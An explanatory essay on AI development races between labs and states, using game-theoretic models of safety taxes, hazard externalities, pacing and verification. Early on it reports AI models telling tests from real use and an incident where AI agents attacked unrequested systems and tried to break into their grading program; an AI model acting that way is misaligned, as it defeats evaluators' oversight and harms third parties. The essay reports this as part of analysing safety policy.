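# Can Technical AI Alignment Resolve Races and Verification Problems Between Developers and States?

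## What is technical alignment, and what problems does a race add to it?

Technical alignment is research and engineering meant to make an AI system reliably do what its developer intends. A developer here is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or a state project that trains the most capable AI models. Alignment work is necessary because engineers train a modern AI model instead of writing its behavior rule by rule. The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function, and training uses enormous amounts of text and other data to adjust the numbers in it until its outputs score well. A network may score well for reasons its developer did not foresee, and may then act in unwanted ways when circumstances change.

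Researchers approach alignment in several ways. They train a model by rewarding or correcting its outputs so that it behaves as intended by default. They also test it in staged situations, which the field calls evaluation, to find out what it can do and whether it misbehaves. Interpretability researchers try to work out which activity inside the network produces which output. Once the model is in use, people or other AI models monitor its actions and raise an alarm when something looks wrong.

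As of late 2026, these methods have improved but are still unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science with over 100 contributing experts, found that it had become harder to get harmful answers out of models, though users could still sometimes do so by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. It also found that researchers understood the inner workings of models poorly, and that testing had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Later in the year, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described in *We Must Pace the Frontier* an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program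 that graded their performance. He wrote that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Amodei is also hopeful, because current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. This is one developer's judgment, but if it is even roughly right, extra time for alignment work is very valuable, and a race makes that time harder to get.

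### What a race adds

A race is a contest in which each party gains by arriving before its rivals, so a party that slows down alone is at a disadvantage. Better alignment methods alone do not determine whether developers will use them, whether outsiders can tell if they do, or how many developers must use them before the danger falls much.

A developer may know a safety method but lack the incentive to use it. Testing takes weeks, safety research takes chips and staff, and a more cautious product may be less useful to customers. The safety tax is the speed, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a paper on the pricing of computing power, credits the term to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and defines it as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one. According to the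 EA Forum entry *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to pay the tax and reducing it. Technical alignment mostly reduces it.

Companies in other industries routinely accept a similar tax because customers, courts and regulators punish them if they don't. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), writing from inside OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that these pressures appear weaker for AI, because buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is and some of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. They explicitly assume that coming first carries at least a moderate advantage. In some markets later entrants do better, and there the pressure to skimp on safety would fade.

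A developer may skip even an easy precaution if most of the benefit goes to others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) calls the danger that one developer's speed creates for others, and that the developer therefore ignores, a hazard externality. In his model of three equal labs, each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. If the labs decided together, they would accept another month of delay for a hazard cut of 0.25 percent. If they decided separately, each would require a cut of 0.75 percent, even without a prize for coming first. A research result that halves the safety tax, which is what a developer gives up by taking care, can leave the externality unchanged because the externality depends on who benefits from that care.

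Rivals also know less about a model than its developer does. A developer testing its own model has the network, the records and the staff who built it, while a rival has only what the developer chooses to publish. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. This makes verification difficult, which means checking, without relying on trust, that another party keeps to an agreed rule. Verification is a different task from alignment testing but has the same weaknesses, because a rival who reads a favorable safety report has to trust both the tests and the people who ran them. One proposal, which Anthropic has committed to, is to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has.

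The number of developers matters because a catastrophe from any one developer's system could harm everybody. In Gan's scenario, three labs each spend half of their compute (the chips, data centers and electricity they run on) on making models more capable, and he assumes that this race carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one lab cuts that research to the level the three would choose together, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. If all three make the same cut, it falls to 6 percent. One lab's cut therefore achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that cuts by all three would achieve. These inputs describe a scenario and do not estimate real risk, but the fraction changes little, to 28 or 30 percent, when the cut is milder.

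It could be too low for a lab in the lead. In Gan's model, labs keep their findings private, but *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out how fast AI knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024 without disclosing the method, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Where followers depend on the leader's discoveries, a leader that slows down also slows them, which a lab that is behind can't do.

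### A game with two players

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a simple model of a race between two countries. Each simultaneously chooses either careful development or fast development that neglects safety. The country that reaches the goal first receives A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If one is careful and the other is fast, the careful country wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country chooses fast development, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and conflict.

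Suppose, for illustration, that A is 12, B is 2 and x is 0.2. Two careful countries can each expect 7, the average of 12 and 2. If one country is careful and the other is fast, the careful one can expect 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 − c = 4 − c, and the fast one 10 − c. Two fast countries can each expect 7 − c. The table shows what one country can expect when the danger is small and when it is large, and includes results for x = 0.3.

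| Own choice, rival's choice | c = 1, x = 0.2 | c = 1, x = 0.3 | c = 5, x = 0.2 | c = 5, x = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Careful, fast | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Fast, careful | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast, fast | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

With c = 1 and x = 0.2, a country gets a higher payoff by going fast, whatever its rival does (9 against 7 if the rival is careful, 6 against 3 if it is fast). Both countries therefore race and get 6 each, when both would have got 7 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the race is its only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which neither country gains by changing its own choice alone. Certainty about the rival's choice does not prevent the race, since a country that is sure the other will be careful still gets more by going fast. Preventing the race requires something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty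 or a later round in which the other side can retaliate.

Now suppose the danger is larger, with c = 5 and x still at 0.2. Against a careful rival, care gives 7 and speed gives 5. Against a fast rival, care gives −1 and speed gives 2. Mutual care is now an equilibrium, and the mutual race still is too. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma, because each country would slow down if it were sure that the other did.

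How sure must it be? Speed always brings an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 3 here, because it improves the odds of winning. Care avoids the cost c, but only if the rival is careful too. If p is the probability that it is, care pays when

p × c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

A country needs to be more than 60 percent confident if c = 5, but no level of confidence is enough if c = 1, because p would have to exceed 3.

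A safety method that slows a careful country less raises x, its chance against a fast rival. If x rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the extra payoff from speed falls from 3 to 2, and the lone careful country's payoff rises by one point. In the prisoner's dilemma, both countries still race, because racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does (8 against 7, or 6 against 4). In the assurance game, the confidence each country needs in the other's restraint before it chooses care drops from 60 to 40 percent. Two countries that each put the other's restraint at 50 percent would now switch from racing to care, but two that put it at 30 percent would still race. As long as any safety tax remains, so that x stays below one half, a country certain that its rival is racing will race too.

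This last result depends on the pessimistic assumption that if one country races, both face the full danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the danger depends on which country wins. Under that assumption, a careful country lowers the risk somewhat even if the other races, and if both fear catastrophe enough, each does best to pause whatever the other does. How much technical work can achieve without an agreement therefore depends a good deal on which assumption holds.

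Which game describes the AI race depends on how much danger the players see. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, considers a game where each side either builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pauses. If a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 50 percent. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding cumulative shared risks to the race could create conditions for cooperation.

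### The main positions

Amodei has long held that safety practices spread through competition, because a company that builds carefully and still succeeds commercially forces its rivals to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top". Since September 2026 he has argued that the industry also needs pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

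Gan thinks development speed needs a limit that binds every developer at once. He expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that what is missing is verification, since two sides that are sure of each other have no reason to defect. Katzke and Futerman also want a verification regime, but they regard a lack of political will as the larger obstacle and think the checks could be enough even if they were far from perfect. The arithmetic above supports their view of the checks if the danger is great, because with x at 0.2 and c at 30, a country needs only a little over 10 percent confidence in its rival.

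Others consider agreement unrealistic and want the side they trust more to stay ahead. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who finds the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" and wants a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence first. The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, has gone further, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the game's terms, he sees a large A − B and a small c.

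Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, dispute that A − B is large. They argue that competition in AI has no finish line and that a lead is worth little because rivals soon copy it. They allow that a lead might last if AI improved itself fast enough, but in May 2026 they doubted this would happen. By September, Amodei reported that AI's growing role in building its successors had sharply accelerated progress, though across the industry and not in one company alone.

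## Why would developers who fear the same disaster still race?

In the game above, each country could only choose care or speed, but a real developer can drop one week of testing, watch a rival do the same, and then drop another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave an early formal account of how competition erodes safety in this way.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

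In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest x − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

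Enmity, e, is a team's loss from a rival's victory divided by its loss from a disaster. A team with e = 1 minds the two equally, and a team with e = 0.1 minds disaster ten times as much. Every team here fears disaster, and its behavior depends on how that fear compares with its fear of losing.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when gain and cost balance, at

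s = µ/(en), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1.

Two bitter rivals (e = 1) with µ = 1 therefore settle at a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. If both chose full safety, each would still win half the time, with no risk of disaster. Neither can bring about that outcome alone, because a team that restores its precautions while the other doesn't becomes less likely to win.

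If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', the weaker ones cut corners on safety and the stronger ones have less need to. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its margin, Δ, and on how much the second team minds losing, e, which runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). Suppose the leader's AI has a probability s of avoiding disaster. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to s − Δ, so winning is worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when s falls to Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. If the leader is 0.3 ahead of a rival with e = 1, the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

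The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ = 2. At that value, differences in capability can be twice as large as what a developer loses by taking full precautions.

| Teams and enmity | No capability known | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

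More teams usually means more danger, because a team with a small chance of winning has little to lose by making its victory riskier. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. The danger then comes from a weak team winning, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

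The effect of information is less settled than the table suggests. If capability matters little and enmity is mild (µ = 0.4, e = 0.5), two teams that know everything about each other face a 73 percent risk of disaster, compared with 82 percent when each knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. All these results assume that the team with the best score is certain to win.

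### What luck changes

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck in research to the model for two states. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the state with the higher score wins. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 percent of the time if m = 1, 73 percent if m = 10 and 99 percent if m = 50. When luck dominates, cutting corners barely improves a state's chance of winning, so states stay careful. Risk generally rises with decisiveness.

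Luck also affects whether openness or secrecy is safer. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, openness is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. Openness lets a state that is far behind see that racing is hopeless, but it also shows two close rivals how close they are. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead decides the race. Even then, the difference can be slight. With the same values and no luck, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent whether knowledge is open or private.

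Their historical examples are suggestive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published their work on fission. By 1942 the US could forecast when it would finish a bomb, and the Manhattan Project grew to 0.4 percent of GDP by 1944. But the US had also entered the war in December 1941, which alone would explain much of the change. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev falsely boasted about his country's missile output. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and by 1961 the US had built 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate disclosure might have prevented that buildup, though a missile count measures effort and is weak evidence of skipped precautions.

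When several developers release powerful AI systems, the danger comes from the losers of the race as well as the winner. If the loser's carelessness can cause half of the harm, each state gets less of the benefit of its own care, which is Gan's hazard externality again. When neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, the safety level that each chooses falls by 45 percent, unless it was already at the maximum. In the same model, a state that fears disaster also takes more risks against an opponent that fears it less.

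### When self-interest yields a pause

Roussel and colleagues replace the sliding scale of safety with a policy choice. Each of two states either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses for maximum safety. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe −C. Losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − W, so the contest is winner-takes-all when W = 1. One state has a head start, given by the capability gap Δ, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

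The combinations of stable choices form four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in the assurance game. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause out of self-interest, without needing assurances. The next table, calculated from the paper's threshold formulas, shows which world two equally capable states are in. They are in the Trust world when C is between the two values shown.

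| Assumptions | Both race if C is below | Both pause regardless if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller prize: W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty: W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries 5% danger: W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Roussel and colleagues present a C larger than 1 as a departure from the 2013 model, but rescaling turns it into enmity of W/(1 + C). In the first row, then, states race if losing is more than about 39 percent as bad as catastrophe, and they pause regardless if it is less than about 10 percent as bad. The earlier lesson still applies when the choice is yes or no instead of a point on a continuous range.

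A capability gap can make a pause harder or easier to reach. If one state has a lead of 0.3, twice the boost that racing provides, and the first row's other values stay the same, the leader pauses at any C, since it still wins 82 percent of the time against a racing laggard. Racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent, so the laggard races unless C exceeds about 3.9. At C = 3, the lead therefore prevents a pause that equal states could have agreed on. At C = 5, both states pause without any agreement, whereas equal states would have had to trust each other. Laggards behave differently in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a laggard that is not very capable leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up.

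The unconditional pause is the paper's most hopeful result, but it depends on a generous definition of pausing. A state that pauses against an equal, racing rival still wins 18 percent of the time. That describes careful development better than a moratorium, because a state that had stopped could not win. If its chance of winning is set to zero and W stays at 1, racing against that rival is better than pausing by 0.425 at every value of C, because the rival's victory carries the same 15 percent danger whether the state races or pauses. Safe Harmony between equal states then disappears, and any remaining possibility of a pause depends on each state's confidence in the other.

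Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But Arbel and Tokson note that President Trump rescinded that order in one of his first acts in office. Growing public alarm is a poor guide to the C of the few people who decide.

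### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the AI commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that nothing like nuclear deterrence can end the race. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its ability to retaliate protects it. But Ash argues that building superintelligence is the same act as using it. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so he considers restraint a mistake unless the chance of doom is well over 50 percent.

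The essay answers with a comparison. A side that is sure its rival will pause gets 0 by pausing too. By building, it gets the value of winning if it keeps control of its AI, and doom if it does not. Pausing is therefore better once

chance of doom > win / (win + doom),

where "doom" is how bad the catastrophe would be. The harm from losing to a rival does not appear, so Ash's fear of a secret rival cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

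That fear does, however, raise how confident each side must be that the other will pause. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. At a 10 percent chance of doom, a side must be certain that its rival will pause for pausing to make sense. At 15 percent it must be 63 percent sure, and at 20 percent, 44 percent sure. If losing is instead three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a 20 percent chance of doom rises to 62 percent. The essay is right about the type of game, and Ash is right that fear of a hidden project could still prevent a pause.

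Katzke and Futerman assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive. A weapon that could overwhelm any army would be ruinous if it escaped control, and a nuclear-armed rival might attack before the weapon was finished. Even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. On these assumptions, winning is worth little more than a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, and the threshold for an assurance game is low.

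A state can still race under those assumptions. Katzke and Futerman imagine a US government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China builds if the US does not. If the government regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, it builds. It does so because it fears China, so good evidence of Chinese restraint would reverse the decision.

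The incentives are different for a government that wants dominance for its own sake or a leader who hopes for personal gain. One commenter on the essay notes that rapid success could let an individual decision-maker live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Winning is so valuable to such a person that they still face a prisoner's dilemma even if the chance of doom is moderate. No single game describes every player, because the payoffs depend on what the people in charge want.

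### Competition without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson deny that there is anything to win. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to take the lead. Companies also copy without permission. Anthropic has documented campaigns by three Chinese companies to train models on its own model's answers, using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but they depend on factories and know-how that nobody can download. To secure a lasting victory in AI, a country would have to cripple its rival while ahead, which few people mean by winning.

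If they are right, the prize shrinks, but competition for income continues. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, their term for AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks) may or may not arrive during these rounds, and countries earn something while they wait. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma from the first table of the previous section (c = 1, x = 0.2), each round without AGI could earn two careful countries 2 each, two fast countries 1 each, and a fast country facing a careful one 3.

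If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, two countries that both stay careful each get a payoff of 25. A country that always races against a rival that never reacts gets 36, so it races. If the rival responds to the first violation by racing from then on, the country gets only about 17 from racing, so it does better by staying careful. But if AGI has a 90 percent chance of arriving in each round, racing yields 9.0 and staying careful yields 7.2, because AGI will probably arrive before the rival can retaliate.

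Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when the finish line is distant or absent, provided that each side can see what the other is doing. In Root's model, however, which includes sabotage and pre-emptive strikes, repetition made competition worse. The effect of repetition depends heavily on whether the other side punishes cheating by resuming the race or by attacking.

### How to tell the games apart

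A country with good evidence that its rival is holding back will slow down in an assurance game but keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma, so its response is the most direct test of which game it is in. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, while the Trump administration speaks of a race it must win. Outside observers can't tell from this whether the US would race in any case or simply does not believe that China is holding back. If China adopted a limit that American inspectors could check, the US response would distinguish between the two explanations.

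Politicians' arguments tend to fit the assurance game. According to Arbel and Tokson, Vice President Vance has worried that a US pause would leave Americans under the sway of Chinese AI. That is a reason to race only if China would not pause as well. But stated reasons are weak evidence, since companies that want lighter regulation at home benefit from the same argument. The argument may also help cause the race it describes, as each side reads the other's spending as a threat.

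Whether there is a prize for winning the race depends partly on how long a lead lasts. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months, which supports Arbel and Tokson. If AI systems that help build their successors start to stretch such gaps to a year or more, the prize will grow and the prisoner's dilemma will become more plausible. For now, Amodei's report that the whole industry is accelerating suggests that leads are not getting longer.

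In the moratorium model, a state with a comfortable lead slows down even when its rival races. A clear leader that keeps going at full speed must therefore think its lead is smaller than it looks, care little about catastrophe, or want something other than to win the race, such as next year's revenue. Better information about rivals could persuade the first kind of leader to slow down, but not the other two.

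## Does better safety technology slow a race or speed it up?

Some safety methods lower the safety tax, while others make hasty development less dangerous. In the two-country game from the opening section, a lower tax cut the confidence that each country needs in the other's restraint from 60 to 40 percent. Making haste less dangerous raises the required confidence, from 60 to 75 percent if the danger, c, falls from 5 to 4 and nothing else changes. If c falls to 2.5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and two countries that had trusted each other and received 7 each now race and receive 4.5 each.

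Most real methods do some of each, so the net effect depends on how much.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan models competing labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. Using a capable model adds danger every month, and training a stronger one adds danger with each gain in capability. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both dangers. In the baseline scenario, a year of safety research cuts all later danger by about 64 percent. A lab that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each level.

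The net benefit, or value of a month (V), is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (H), which is the sum of the monthly risks. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of 1.39. If V is 1 percent, another month lowers H by 0.01.

A lab weighs this against what it loses by arriving a month later. It loses r, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. It also loses some of its chance at the commercial prize. That loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. With three labs, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, the loss is 2.5 percent. (At this κ, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.) The month therefore costs the lab 2.75 percent in all. Because of the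 hazard externality, the lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it accepts the delay only if V is at least three times that cost:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month.

Under a common rule, one of the labs still wins the prize, and the industry takes all the danger into account. The hurdle is then r, or 0.25 percent a month, which is 33 times lower.

| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
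|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, head start counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Reaching the 6 percent figure requires labs to nearly stop capability research and to wait more than four extra years. A rule that allows only one year of delay leaves the risk at 47 percent. The prize and the hazard externality also reinforce each other. Risk falls to 12 percent without the prize, and to 33 percent if the prize stays but each lab counts all the danger from its own research.

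One lab's restraint slows the race much less than a common rule would, and it can even lead rivals to speed up. With three labs, rivals respond to a small cut this way if the prize is less than three times what each lab is worth without it. Open publication works much better in the model. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance everyone's frontier. Each lab would then bear all the danger its research added, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish after a delay and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish, so open publication would slow the race less than it does in the model.

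### How much of a safety gain turns into speed

Gan tests better safety technology by making safety research more or less productive and letting the labs choose their speed again.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep research at 50% | Research share that racing labs choose | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 × baseline | 86% | 95% | 89% | 7.4% |
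| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 × baseline | 63% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 × baseline | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 2 × baseline | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

Better safety technology speeds up this race but still makes it safer. If safety research became 1.25 times as productive and no lab changed speed, risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because labs speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the three improvements above the baseline, the speedup cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

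When safety technology starts out worse, the same kind of improvement slows the race. As productivity rises from three quarters of the baseline to the full baseline, labs cut capability research from 95 to 50 percent of compute. More productive safety research lets each month of delay remove a larger fraction of the danger ahead, but it also leaves less danger to remove. As productivity increases, V rises until the second effect outweighs the first, then falls. If safety research achieved nothing, waiting would only prolong exposure, and even a common rule would not slow development. The baseline lies close to the turning point for racing labs, so the model is little help in determining which side of it today's labs are on.

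In a second test, every lab's share of compute for safety rises from 5 to 25 percent. Labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, all the compute that is left, and risk falls only to 53.6 percent. Gan's formulas imply that risk would fall to about 46 percent if the research share stayed at 50 percent. With the same safety share under a common rule, risk would be 4.1 percent. Gan uses this test to bound what safety audits like those in the White House Accord could achieve without a limit on speed.

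When something other than safety technology sets the pace of capability research, developers don't offset safety gains by moving faster. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers a single regulated lab that keeps capability research at 50 percent of its compute and diverts compute from serving customers to safety. Devoting a constant 14.8 percent to safety lowers risk from 75 to 58 percent. If the lab instead starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and tapers off, risk falls to 51 percent for the same loss of services. Starting high works better because safety knowledge gained early reduces all later risk, and customers lose less when compute is diverted while the models are still weak.

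The scenario's 18 months and 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set κ, the value of a head start, so that racing labs would choose to spend 50 percent of their compute on research. The model assumes a racing speed and attributes to the prize whatever the other motives leave unexplained, so it can't establish that labs race because they are competing for a prize. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the refitted hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule lowers risk to 3.8 percent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed.

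Labs in the model also cannot choose how much to spend on safety. A real lab could respond to better methods by cutting its safety budget, and it might then lose more than a third of the gain.

### When safety advances alongside capability

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can continuously adjust their speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster that can depend on how far the leader has passed it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing together along the threshold at speed g.

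A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slowdown offsets part of the loss from its own. If a firm slows down while its rival races, it gives up (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these losses with the effective hazard, the danger of racing expressed as a single constant rate.

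- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the assurance game.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and the hazard is a constant 0.3 anywhere above the threshold. If safety advances at half of top speed (g = 0.5), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. At g = 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and either outcome is stable. At g = 0.9, they are 0.1 and 0.2, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety progress ends the race without any agreement, because firms that stay safe give up little growth.

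Making fast development safer has the opposite effect. If g stays at 0.8 and a new method halves the hazard above the threshold from 0.3 to 0.15, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Two firms that had been advancing without danger would start to race, which would expose them to the remaining hazard.

The result also depends on how the hazard begins. In the example, the full hazard appears as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, but it might instead start at zero and grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. The next table shows the cutoffs for that case, using the paper's formulas with α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3. Steepness is the hazard added by each unit of distance.

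| Speed of safety progress, g | Pacing is an equilibrium if steepness is at least | Racing is an equilibrium if steepness is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Approaching 1 | 2 | 4 |

Faster safety progress again favors pacing, but at a steepness of 3, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1. This is because faster safety progress reduces what firms lose by waiting but also makes racing less dangerous, since racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly.

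However, such a race is much less deadly. The hazard racing firms accumulate by any given date is proportional to 1 − g, so it is one fiftieth as large at g = 0.99 as at g = 0.5. The firms would still reach disaster eventually if they never stopped, but they would have far longer to change course.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances by itself at a steady rate and that firms know where the threshold is. Real labs pay for much of the safety research, and nobody can say exactly which capabilities are safe. A firm that overestimates the threshold could cross it while trying to pace itself.

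### What rivals can see

Labs use new models internally before they release them, so a rival sees only older capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the delay, and keeps that lead when its rival finds out and starts to race. In the middle range of danger, firms therefore keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access like an employee's.

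Better safety technology makes pacing more resistant to secrecy. The secret lead grows at rate 1 − g, so there is less to gain from cheating when safety advances quickly. With the table's profits and discounting and a constant hazard of 0.6, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 roughly triples the longest delay at which pacing survives.

The previous section described the opposite danger, that openness can make two close rivals cut corners. In those models, each team chooses its safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how hard it competes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond when it sees its rival speed up, and the expectation of that response deters cheating. Openness is therefore more likely to help when developers can react to one another over months or years than when one decision settles the contest.

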